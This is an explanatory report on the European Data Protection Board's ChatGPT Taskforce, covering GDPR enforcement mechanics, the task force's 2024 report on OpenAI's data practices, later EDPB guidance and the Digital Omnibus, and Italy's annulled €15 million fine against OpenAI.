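# The European Data Protection Board's ChatGPT Taskforce and its extension to AI enforcement

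## Why the task force was created and what powers it has

The ChatGPT Taskforce is a working group of European privacy regulators. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body that brings together the national data protection authorities, set it up on 13 April 2023. Several authorities were then looking into ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI had launched the previous November. The procedure that normally brings European authorities to a single decision did not apply to OpenAI, so the EDPB created the task force to help them share what they learned. In February 2025 it extended the group's remit to AI enforcement in general. The task force has no enforcement powers of its own and cannot open an investigation, fine a company or tell a national authority what to decide.

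### Enforcement under the GDPR

That procedure is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on the use of personal data, which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR has no central enforcer. Each member state has its own data protection authority (a "supervisory authority" or SA in EDPB documents). Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which are in the European Economic Area (EEA) but not the EU, also apply the law.

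Under Article 58, an authority can demand information from a company, audit it and enter its premises. If the authority finds a breach, it can reprimand the company, order it to change its practice, ban the processing temporarily or permanently, and impose a fine. Article 83 caps fines for the most serious breaches at €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. "Processing" means almost anything done with personal data, from collecting it to deleting it. The company or body that decides why and how the data is processed is called the controller and is responsible for compliance.

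On this basis alone, a company with customers in thirty countries would answer to thirty regulators. The GDPR's remedy is the one-stop-shop, which ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* contrasts with a "free-for-all" of national watchdogs. The authority of the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases, and the company gets a single decision. This lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, who have four weeks to object. If the lead authority does not accept an objection, the EDPB settles the dispute by a binding vote.

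Much therefore depends on where a company's main establishment is. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 8/2022 on identifying a controller or processor's lead supervisory authority* (2023), it is normally the company's place of central administration in the Union. If another EU office takes the decisions about the purposes and means of processing and has the power to have them carried out, that office is the main establishment instead. Having servers in a place does not make it the main establishment. The company names its own main establishment, but authorities can challenge the choice and ask for proof. A company can have two lead authorities. In one of the guidelines' examples, a Frankfurt bank leaves all decisions about insurance data to its Vienna office, so the Austrian authority leads on insurance and the Hessian one on banking.

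None of this helps with a company that has no establishment in the Union. Under Article 4(23) of the GDPR, processing is cross-border if it takes place in the context of the activities of a controller's establishments in more than one member state, or if the controller has a single establishment but the processing substantially affects people in more than one member state. Both definitions require an establishment in the Union. The law firm William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* notes that OpenAI had none in early 2023. Its processing was therefore not legally cross-border, even though ChatGPT had users all over Europe.

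The GDPR applied to OpenAI because the law also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. With some exceptions, these companies must appoint a representative there. But according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the EDPB's position is that a representative is not an establishment and that companies without an establishment cannot use the one-stop-shop.

Each national authority was therefore competent on its own territory and could open its own investigation, as The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* also points out. The authorities had a general duty to cooperate and to help one another on request, but they had no lead authority, no shared draft and no procedure that required anyone to reconcile their conclusions. As a result, one country could ban ChatGPT while another found nothing wrong with it.

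### The founding and the mandate

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act, ordering OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Germany's federal commissioner said Germany could follow, according to Reuters' *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force* (2023), and on 13 April the Spanish authority announced a preliminary investigation.

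The EDPB met remotely that same day, and the Garante gave an update on ChatGPT under "any other business". According to the minutes of the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023), the members discussed the need for consistent enforcement and decided to launch a task force to exchange information and encourage cooperation on possible enforcement actions. The secretariat was to gather participants from the authorities "interested in joining". Membership was therefore voluntary, at least at the start, although William Fry describes the task force as including every EU authority. The members also agreed to prepare a separate mandate for one of the EDPB's expert subgroups to work on generative AI as a whole.

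Nine months later, that second mandate still did not exist. At the EDPB's *89th Plenary meeting* (2024), on 16 January, the members unanimously asked two subgroups, one for the GDPR's key provisions and one for technology, to draft a request for it. They disagreed on whether to keep the task force to ChatGPT or extend it to other generative AI tools. Seventeen EU members voted to keep it narrow, ten voted to extend it and one abstained. The minutes count the EEA members from outside the EU separately, with one for the narrow mandate and two for the wider one. Business Post's *EU data regulators split on proposal to expand powers of 'ChatGPT taskforce'* added the two groups together and reported a split of 18 to 12.

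The published minutes don't record either side's reasons, but more than a third of the members already thought a task force limited to one company's product was too narrow, thirteen months before the EDPB adopted that view.

The January decision also settled what the task force was for. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) sets out three tasks:

- to exchange information between authorities about their dealings with OpenAI and their enforcement activities concerning ChatGPT;
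- to facilitate the coordination of what authorities communicate publicly about that enforcement;
- to identify "swiftly" a list of issues on which the different enforcement actions need a common approach.

The last of the mandate's three tasks only requires the task force to list the issues that need a common approach, although William Fry summarises it as establishing a common approach to the investigations. The authorities decide whether to adopt a common approach and apply it in their own decisions. None of the three tasks required a public report, but the members decided that the task force should publish one on its activities, limited to ChatGPT.

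### What the task force cannot do, and what the EDPB can

EDPB task forces have a limited legal basis. For an earlier one, the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the supervisory authorities within the 101 Task Force* (2023) cites Article 70(1)(u) of the GDPR, under which the EDPB promotes cooperation and the exchange of information between authorities. That provision transfers no powers. The authorities that investigated OpenAI did so under Article 58, each in its own name, and any of them could hear its colleagues' views in the task force and still decide differently.

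The EDPB as a whole has stronger tools, and the GDPR attaches legal consequences to each.

The EDPB's mildest power is to issue an opinion under Article 64. Any authority, the EDPB's chair or the European Commission can request one on a matter of general application or one with effects in more than one member state. The EDPB adopts the opinion by simple majority, normally within eight weeks. An opinion is not binding in the way a judgment is, but if an authority does not follow it, another authority or the Commission can ask the EDPB for a binding decision on the matter. The members take these requests seriously. At the January 2024 meeting, they learned that the Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg authorities intended to request an opinion on "pay or OK", the practice of making users choose between accepting tracking and paying. The EDPB postponed a vote on its own guidance project on the subject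 so that the subgroup in charge could take the opinion into account.

At the meeting that founded the task force, the EDPB also used Article 65, the dispute procedure at the end of the one-stop-shop. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead authority for Meta, had drafted a decision on the company's transfers of Facebook data to the United States. Several other authorities objected, and they could not reach a consensus. The EDPB (2023) said in its press release of 13 April that its binding decision settled whether the DPC had to include a fine, an order to bring the processing into compliance, or both. Twenty-seven EU members voted in favour and one abstained. The DPC then had at most a month to issue a final decision based on the EDPB's, and in May it fined Meta €1.2 billion. ChatGPT was the next item on the meeting's agenda, and the same members asked who would like to join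 a group on it.

Article 66 lets an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people bypass the usual cooperation procedure and impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. If the authority thinks final measures are urgently needed, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent opinion or an urgent binding decision, which the EDPB adopts within two weeks by simple majority. The Garante did not need Article 66 in March 2023 because there was no lead authority to bypass, so its ordinary powers were enough.

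The EDPB could not use its main route to a binding decision on OpenAI in 2023, because that route starts from a lead authority's draft and OpenAI had no lead authority. An Article 64 opinion was available, since ChatGPT plainly had effects in more than one member state, and an authority that ignored the opinion could have ended up facing a binding decision. European law therefore had some means of forcing agreement, but somebody had to request the opinion, and the procedure suits a question of law better than the facts of an ongoing investigation. In April 2023 the authorities were still finding out what OpenAI did with people's data, so a forum where they could compare findings was a reasonable choice at that stage.

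The original gap closed for new cases less than a year after the task force was founded, when OpenAI set up an establishment in Ireland. The DPC has been its lead authority since 15 February 2024. Other authorities continued the investigations they had already opened, and the task force remained the place to coordinate them.

### Earlier task forces

The EDPB had already set up two task forces in response to mass complaints by noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation that brings cases against companies across Europe.

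The first task force followed the *Schrems II* judgment of 16 July 2020, in which the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission decision that many companies had relied on to send personal data to the United States. A month later noyb lodged 101 complaints about websites that used Google Analytics or Facebook Business Tools, arguing that the sites were still sending visitors' data there through these tools. The EDPB created the 101 Task Force on 2 September 2020 so that the authorities would handle the complaints consistently.

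Its members reached the following positions, which the EDPB published in March 2023. Companies could not sign standard contractual clauses retroactively to cover transfers they had already made. Encryption by the American provider was not a safeguard if the law required that provider to hand over the keys. Masking a visitor's internet address did not help if it happened only after all the data had reached the United States. A website operator that chose such a tool for its own purposes was generally a controller and could not leave compliance to Google or Facebook.

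Following this work, eight national authorities (those of Austria, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Hungary, Italy and Spain) had decided cases by the time of the report. So had the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, in a complaint against the European Parliament. Authorities ordered website operators to comply with the rules on transfers and, where necessary, to stop the transfer. Some operators dropped the tools before any decision came. The participating authorities say their common assessment made consistent decisions possible, though they were judging their own work. These decisions came out before the report, which suggests that the meetings mattered more than the document. Under a disclaimer in the report, its positions are those of the participating authorities and do not represent the EDPB's.

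The Cookie Banner Taskforce is the closer precedent, because its authorities also had to work largely without the one-stop-shop. That mechanism does not apply to the rules on placing cookies, which come from a different law, the ePrivacy Directive. Between May 2021 and August 2022, eighteen authorities received several hundred noyb complaints about cookie banner design, according to CNIL's *EDPB adopts final report of outcome of the cookie banner task force* (2023). Those that wished to take part met thirteen times, with the French and Austrian authorities coordinating.

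The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the Cookie Banner Taskforce* (2023) presents the outcome as a "common denominator" and a "minimum threshold". The members agreed unanimously on some points, such as that pre-ticked boxes do not amount to consent, but declined to set a general standard for the colour or contrast of buttons. They disagreed on whether a banner may offer an "accept" button without an equally direct way to refuse. A "vast majority" saw an infringement, while a few authorities held that they could not find one because the ePrivacy Directive does not expressly mention a reject option. The task force could not overrule the minority, so it published both views.

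Van Quathem, Oberschelp de Meneses and Valat (2023), lawyers at Covington & Burling, pointed out in *EDPB Publishes Report of Cookie Banners Taskforce* that such a report does not have the interpretative value of EDPB guidance. National requirements and guidance continued to apply in full alongside it. Unlike the 101 Task Force's report, the cookie banner report lists no national decisions. The CNIL expected the agreed positions to let authorities finish dealing with their complaints, but it did not need the position on the missing reject button, because it had already taken the majority's view in its own guidelines and in several sanctions.

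## The May 2024 report on ChatGPT and the guidance that followed

The task force adopted its only public report on 23 May 2024, and the EDPB published it the next day. Several national investigations into OpenAI were still open, so the participating authorities gave only "preliminary views". Their analysis covers the period from November 2022 to February 2024, before OpenAI came under the Irish authority.

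The report's annex contains a joint questionnaire, which several authorities sent to OpenAI, according to The Decoder. The questions cover OpenAI's legal basis for using personal data, what it tells the people concerned, how it secures the data, how long it keeps the data and how people can exercise their rights. Authorities that ask the same questions can compare the answers, so the annex may have been the most useful part for investigators. William Fry suggests that other AI companies use the questionnaire as a compliance checklist.

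The authorities also said in advance that OpenAI could not excuse a breach by arguing that compliance was technically impossible. Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies to build data protection into their processing from the design stage.

### Web scraping and legitimate interest

A controller needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. To assess OpenAI's, the task force divided the processing into five stages, a distinction that the Irish law firm Philip Lee found helpful:

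1. collecting training data, by web scraping or by reusing existing datasets;
2. preparing the data, for instance by filtering them;
3. training the model;
4. handling users' prompts and generating answers;
5. training the model further on the prompts.

Collection, preparation and training affect anyone whose name appears on a public website, including people who have never used ChatGPT. OpenAI cannot realistically ask all of them for consent, and it relied on legitimate interest instead.

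That legal basis has three conditions. The company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, such as developing a chatbot. It must need the personal data for that purpose, meaning no less intrusive method would work equally well. And the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest, taking into account what those people could reasonably expect to happen to their data.

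The balancing is hardest for scraping, because it collects so much data and the people concerned usually don't know about it. The task force held that safeguards can tip the balance in the company's favour. A developer could define precise criteria for what it collects, exclude certain categories of data and sources such as public social media profiles, and delete or anonymise personal data before training. The developer has to prove that these measures work.

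Article 9 of the GDPR also prohibits processing sensitive data, such as data on health, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", but as 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* points out, data can be publicly accessible without meeting that condition. For example, a newspaper may report a politician's illness that the politician never made public. The task force accepted that a developer can hardly examine every scraped dataset case by case. It expected developers to filter out sensitive data during collection and to delete any that got through immediately afterwards.

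OpenAI also relied on legitimate interest to train ChatGPT on users' prompts, uploaded files and feedback, and it let users opt out. The task force mainly demanded that OpenAI clearly tell users about the training, which would count when weighing OpenAI's interests against users' rights.

Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, objected that the report left unresolved the central question of whether legitimate interest can justify scraping the web to train AI. She is right, because the authorities explained the test for legitimate interest but did not apply it to OpenAI. The Garante ruled on the company's legal basis in its own case. In *Using special categories of data for training LLMs*, Moerel and Storm, two lawyers at Morrison & Foerster, nevertheless describe an "unusual pro-innovation approach", because the authorities accepted that developers of large language models (LLMs) can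 potentially rely on legitimate interest at all. They contrast this with the Dutch authority's position that scraping is almost always unlawful. The task force therefore left legitimate interest available as a possible legal basis without saying what a developer had to do to rely on it, and a national authority could still reject it.

Moerel and Storm were much less happy with the position on sensitive data. The two lawyers think a strict reading of Article 9 amounts to a ban on LLMs. A model that can answer questions about heads of state or political speeches has to learn from texts about public figures, which are full of political opinions, religious beliefs and illnesses that other people made public.

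Moerel and Storm proposed a solution based on the EU Court of Justice's 2019 judgment in *GC and Others*, which concerned search engines. A search engine would also be impossible to run if the operator had to check every page for sensitive data before linking to it. The Court therefore held that the prohibition applies to the operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means checking a link when the person concerned asks for its removal. They would treat AI developers the same way. If someone objected to an answer containing sensitive data, the developer would either block the answer or show that the public interest in the information justified it. Moerel and Storm restrict the argument largely to public figures and doubt that developers have a legitimate interest in including private individuals in a model's answers at all.

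The comparison with search engines is imperfect because a search engine links to a page that someone else wrote and the reader can check, while a language model generates its own sentences, which may not match any page.

### Fairness and transparency

The GDPR's fairness principle prohibits processing that is unjustifiably detrimental, discriminatory, unexpected or misleading to the people concerned. The task force concluded from this that OpenAI may not make users responsible for compliance, for example through a clause in its terms and conditions making them responsible for their inputs. Anyone who offers a chatbot to the public has to assume that people will sooner or later enter personal data. If a user types in the medical diagnosis of a colleague who never agreed to OpenAI's terms, and the model later includes it in an answer to a stranger, OpenAI cannot defend itself by arguing that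 it had forbidden the user to enter the diagnosis.

OpenAI's duty to inform people depends on how it got their data. Under Article 13, it must inform users directly if it trains on their prompts. For scraped data, the task force considered it "usually not practicable or possible" to inform each person, as quoted by Verdict. Article 14(5)(b) has an exemption for such cases, but a company that uses it must still protect people in other ways, including by publishing the information.

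### Accuracy and the wrong birth date

On 29 April 2024, less than a month before the report, noyb sent the Austrian authority a complaint that shows why the accuracy principle matters. The complainant was an unnamed public figure, but Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune that it was him (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024).

ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for Schrems when asked. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), he asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and OpenAI refused because it had no way of correcting such data. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would have suppressed everything else about him. He had also asked what data OpenAI held on him and where they came from, and noyb says OpenAI disclosed nothing about either.

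A language model can get a date wrong because it generates text by predicting likely next words, so it can produce a plausible date without having looked one up. The task force wanted OpenAI to warn users explicitly that the text may be "biased or made up". Such a notice serves transparency because a user who reads it may check the date elsewhere.

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) requires the data themselves to be correct, and the controller must take every reasonable step to erase or rectify them if they are not. Even with a warning, the date is still wrong, ChatGPT can give it to other users, and Schrems cannot get it corrected. The task force therefore concluded that warnings help but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*.

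OpenAI can argue that Article 5(1)(d) measures accuracy against the purpose of the processing, and the task force noted that the purpose of training ChatGPT is not necessarily to provide correct facts. But the task force added that users are likely to take the answers as facts, and that the accuracy principle applies in any case. It did not explain what would satisfy the principle. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, concluded that a system that cannot produce accurate results may not be used to generate data about individuals. The authorities did not go that far, although it is hard to see what else follows if warnings are not enough, correction is impossible and that impossibility does not excuse non-compliance.

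The taskforce's treatment of individual rights leaves the same gap. It asked OpenAI to keep improving how people can exercise their rights, and noted that OpenAI steered users from rectification to erasure when rectification was not feasible. GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* infers that people cannot get false information corrected but can stop ChatGPT from generating it. Schrems, however, could not block false information about himself without also blocking every other answer about him.

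His case then stalled over which authority was competent to handle it. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the proceedings, records that the Austrian authority attempted a settlement on 23 May 2024, the day the task force adopted its report, and said it would send the complaint to Ireland if that failed. noyb asked the authority not to apply the one-stop-shop. In September the authority decided that it was not solely competent, and in January 2025 the DPC passed the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its AI cases, shows the complaint still pending two years and five months after filing.

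On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) filed another complaint with the Norwegian authority, this time over a far more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to stop producing such results. noyb's lawyer dismissed OpenAI's notice that the chatbot can make mistakes as a "tiny disclaimer" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Norway OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*). This complaint, too, is now with the DPC as lead authority, and noyb still listed it as pending twenty months after filing.

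By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT no longer repeated the murder story. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports noyb's explanation that the chatbot had gained internet access and could look Holmen up. This corrected the answer but did not necessarily change the model. Whether Holmen can demand more depends on whether the model itself contains personal data.

### Does a language model contain personal data?

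In a discussion paper of July 2024, the Hamburg data protection authority argued that storing a language model is not processing of personal data. A model breaks its training text into fragments called tokens and stores numerical relationships between them, and in the authority's view these numbers hold no information about an identifiable person. An editor's note to Moerel and Storm's article attributes the same position to the Danish authority and gives two consequences. People cannot direct their rights at the model itself, and a company may lawfully use a model in an AI system even if the developer violated the GDPR in training it. People would keep their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. On this view, Schrems could complain about the wrong date in an answer but could not demand that the date be corrected in the model, because the model would not contain it.

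In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB found that AI models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. It adopted the opinion on 17 December 2024 at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), following the DPC's dealings with Meta over AI training. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract training data about individuals from it, or obtain such data through prompts, intentionally or not, must be insignificant. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities therefore have to examine each model individually, along with the developer's evidence of testing and resistance to attack.

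The EDPB also disagreed with Hamburg about the effects of unlawful training. If personal data remain in the model, unlawful training can make later use unlawful as well, and a company that deploys someone else's model should check how the developer trained it. If the developer has truly anonymised the model, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, so the earlier violation does not make that operation unlawful.

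The opinion confirmed that developers can in principle rely on legitimate interest and left the outcome to the national authorities, much as the task force had done. Unlike the task force's report, it was the EDPB's own view and had the legal weight of an Article 64 opinion.

### The 2026 guidelines on web scraping

The EDPB gave more detailed answers in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which it adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026. The guidelines apply to private companies that scrape other people's websites, hire someone to do it or reuse a scraped dataset. They do not cover companies that train on data from their own services.

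The EDPB now gives examples, one of which comes close to answering Jarovsky's question. In it, a company develops a text generator using only freely accessible sources whose content the people concerned have manifestly made public. The company respects copyright holders' objections, limits how much the model memorises and repeats, restricts problematic outputs, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources in a public privacy policy. The EDPB considers that such a company would generally pass the balancing test. By contrast, a company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, without additional measures to protect the data or prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest.

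This is a valid answer for an unusually careful developer. But the favourable case does not cover much of the web's information about people, because others wrote it, as in Moerel and Storm's example of press coverage of public figures.

Whether people can reasonably expect their data to be scraped depends partly on the website. They can if the platform allows scraping and tells its users so, but not if it forbids AI training and blocks automated access, for instance through a robots.txt file, which lists pages that scrapers should avoid. But the absence of such a file is not consent. The EDPB also advises developers to skip websites that clearly oppose scraping, and to let people object before collection begins.

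The guidelines limit the exemption from informing people individually. A developer that scrapes twenty years of forum posts without direct identifiers can publish a general notice. If it collects recent posts from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, it has to contact them.

On sensitive data, the EDPB draws a stricter conclusion from the *GC and Others* judgment than Moerel and Storm did. A developer can rely on it only if the processing sufficiently resembles a search engine's, the developer collects sensitive data incidentally, and it cannot reliably tell in advance what the data contain. Even then, without waiting for complaints, the developer must filter before collection, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds them, test whether anyone can extract them from the model, and monitor the outputs. The EDPB also expects developers to consider "unlearning",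 the removal of specific information from a trained model, as the techniques improve.

The advice on accuracy is the least satisfying. The EDPB recommends reliable sources, timestamps and spot checks, and it repeats that outputs containing personal data must comply with the accuracy principle. These measures reduce errors that a model learns from inaccurate data. They help someone like Schrems much less, because a model can make up a birth date even if every document in its training data is correct.

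### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, while the EDPB was interpreting the GDPR, the European Commission proposed to amend it through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposed Article 88c would state in the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, and the proposed Article 9(2)(k) would create an exception for sensitive data in that context. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, and its proposed Article 41a would have given a body other than the EDPB the power to interpret that definition, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains.

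The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) responded in February 2026 with Joint Opinion 2/2026, which opposed the new definition and asked the legislators to delete Article 41a. But they favoured the change on AI training if it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026).

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, initially went further than the regulators and opposed Article 88c altogether in a compromise text of 15 April. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the matter as settled. But the Council restored the provision as Article 88bis in its negotiating position, which it announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

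Commentators disagree about what the amendment would change. Cornelißen (2026) argues in *Daten-Omnibus* that companies would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights, because Article 6(1)(f) requires it. The text also confirms the right to object and requires safeguards for all AI processing. Schrems calls the provision a "digital expropriation" in noyb's *AI*, a statement of 23 October, and noyb argues that it would automatically treat AI companies' interests as overriding, while the safeguards merely repeat existing duties. On Cornelißen's reading, the amendment mostly confirms what the EDPB had accepted in Opinion 28/2024, whereas on noyb's reading it removes the balancing on which the task force's whole analysis of scraping rested.

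The Council's version resembles the EDPB's July guidelines on sensitive data. It allows such data in a training set only if their presence is incidental and residual. A company that finds sensitive data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The Council also left the wording of the definition of personal data unchanged. Under its version, the EDPB would explain how companies should pseudonymise and anonymise data, and so would keep the interpretive role that Article 41a threatened.

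Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, although noyb counts Germany among the position's supporters. The proposed changes are not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and its political groups still disagreed widely in October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission can negotiate a final text only after the Parliament settles its position. A separate omnibus amending the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but it did not change the GDPR's rules on AI training.

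## Italy's case against OpenAI and the transfer of authority to Ireland

Of the national authorities that investigated ChatGPT, only Italy's Garante published a final decision on the chatbot's launch. It fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, and the Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. The court held that only Ireland's DPC had the authority to decide the case when the Garante issued its decision. It did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

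### The ban and the nine conditions

On 20 March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial credit card details of some paying subscribers. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day and reported the breach within the GDPR's 72-hour limit, but only to the DPC. According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its final decision in the case, OpenAI was about to set up an Irish subsidiary and assumed that the DPC would inform the other authorities, but the Garante learned of the breach from the press. The company founded OpenAI Ireland on 24 March, the day after it reported the breach.

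The breach potentially affected only 440 people in Italy, but it prompted the Garante to look at ChatGPT as a whole. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order that temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The order cited four reasons besides the breach: OpenAI did not properly inform people about its use of their data, it had no legal basis for training on that data, ChatGPT gave false information about people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from using it, although OpenAI's terms excluded them. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

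On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining the training to users and non-users;
- show users the notice before they registered;
- let non-users, as well as users, object to training on data collected from third parties;
- let users object to training on their conversations, if it relied on legitimate interest;
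- correct false data about people on request, or delete the data if correction was technically impossible;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and choose consent or legitimate interest instead;
- ask users their age.

The other two conditions were a proper age verification system by 30 September and an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. It had published a new privacy policy, chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis, and created forms for objecting to training and requesting deletion. New users had to enter their date of birth, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed. OpenAI was still researching how to correct inaccurate personal data, and in the meantime people could send correction requests by email or through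 the form. A year later, Schrems found that OpenAI still could not correct his date of birth.

Because children can get past a date-of-birth field by lying, OpenAI hired Yoti, an age verification company, in September 2023 to check the ages of users in Italy. Yoti estimates a user's age from a selfie or checks an identity document or credit card, and sends OpenAI only the result and a session number.

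On 15 May, the deadline for the information campaign, *La Repubblica* carried an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and OpenAI bought space in two newspapers. It also proposed publishing an educational video jointly with the Garante. The Garante objected strongly because the order required OpenAI to agree the campaign with it in advance, and OpenAI had not done so. OpenAI offered to add television and radio messages, but in June the Garante found these plans inadequate too.

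### The decision of November 2024

The Garante notified OpenAI of the charges on 26 January 2024. Apart from the charge about the campaign, they concerned OpenAI's practices up to 30 March 2023. OpenAI submitted a written defence in March and appeared at a hearing in April. By then the DPC had become OpenAI's lead authority.

OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had started as a research preview and that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU discovered it and used it as a service. The Garante replied that a company offers a service through its own actions, whether or not it expects customers. ChatGPT had been available for free in the EU since 30 November 2022, and OpenAI and its outside lawyers started on the GDPR paperwork about six weeks later.

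The Garante found five infringements. It also gave each one a date on which it considered the infringement complete, which became important in court.

| Infringement | Complete on | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| No proof of a legal basis for training before launch | 30 November 2022 | €9 million, together with the next two |
| Inadequate information for users and non-users | 30 November 2022 | included above |
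| No age verification | 30 November 2022 | included above |
| Failure to report the breach to the Garante | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| Failure to carry out the campaign as ordered | 15 May 2023 | €5.68 million |

The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen any legal basis before the launch, because the first draft of its assessment dated from 24 February 2023. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest can justify training a language model, and it referred the question of whether OpenAI's choice was valid to the DPC. Jarovsky's objection to the task force's report therefore also applies to the Italian decision, since neither resolved whether OpenAI's training was lawful.

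On transparency, the Garante criticised OpenAI's privacy policy because it was available only in English and described training on conversations as improving the service. Non-users received no information. OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts, papers and other publications since 2016, but the Garante saw no reason why an ordinary person would have read them.

OpenAI also argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification. The Garante relied on the company's own terms, which required users aged 13 to 17 to have a parent's permission. Since OpenAI provided the service on the basis of a contract, it had to be able to show that its contracts with teenagers were valid.

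The total fine was about 1.58 per cent of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023. The Garante considered most of the infringements serious because ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy and its training potentially affected everyone in the country with information about them on the web. OpenAI replied that the infringements had lasted only four months, but the Garante thought they had ended only because of its ban. The Garante also ordered a new six-month information campaign on radio, on television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine within 60 days but went to court instead.

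The decision discusses the task force's report only in connection with the accuracy charge. The Garante cited the task force's view that warning users does not release OpenAI from the accuracy principle. It then declined to rule on the charge because OpenAI was still working on the problem and the infringement was therefore continuing. The Garante referred this charge, too, to the Irish authority, so the task force's clearest legal position played no part in the fine.

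### Why the court annulled the decision

The DPC became OpenAI's lead authority on 15 February 2024. The Garante kept the infringements that were complete by that date and sent the continuing ones to the DPC.

Both the Garante and OpenAI relied on the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019). The GDPR has no rule for a company that moves its main establishment, or sets up its first one in the EEA, during an investigation. The French and Swedish authorities had asked when an authority's competence becomes final, which could be when a complaint arrives, when the authority opens an investigation, when it starts the decision-making procedure or when it decides the case.

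If a company sets up its first establishment in the EEA during a case, the authority in that country takes over as lead authority and continues the case in cooperation with the others. It can use the evidence the first authority collected, and the first authority's earlier acts remain valid. The EDPB chose the final decision as the cutoff for this transfer because it considered that moment easy to determine. It also wanted the authority in the country of establishment to decide the case, because that authority can enforce the result there.

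The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) applied this rule to the dates. When the Garante issued the charges on 26 January 2024, OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EEA, so the Garante was entitled to start the procedure. Twenty days later, the DPC formally recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's establishment. The Garante had not yet issued a final decision, so it should have sent the whole case to Dublin at once. Instead, it issued its own decision more than eight months later, and the court annulled all of it, including the order for a new campaign.

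The Garante had argued that the opinion covers only continuing infringements. In paragraph 16, the EDPB wrote that the questions before it "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". The court answered that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that the EDPB was simply explaining that a company is more likely to change its establishment during a long infringement than a short one.

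The Garante also invoked the principle that the law in force at the time of an act governs it, arguing that the one-stop-shop did not apply to OpenAI when it committed the infringements. The court replied that the GDPR had applied throughout, and that OpenAI's new establishment in Ireland was a change of fact rather than of law.

The court also saw practical problems with the Garante's approach. Whether an infringement is complete or continuing is part of the merits, so a judge would have to examine the merits to find out whether the authority was allowed to decide the case. The approach could also split a case among several authorities, as had happened here. The court noted that other authorities investigating the same conduct had given up their cases and sent their files to Ireland.

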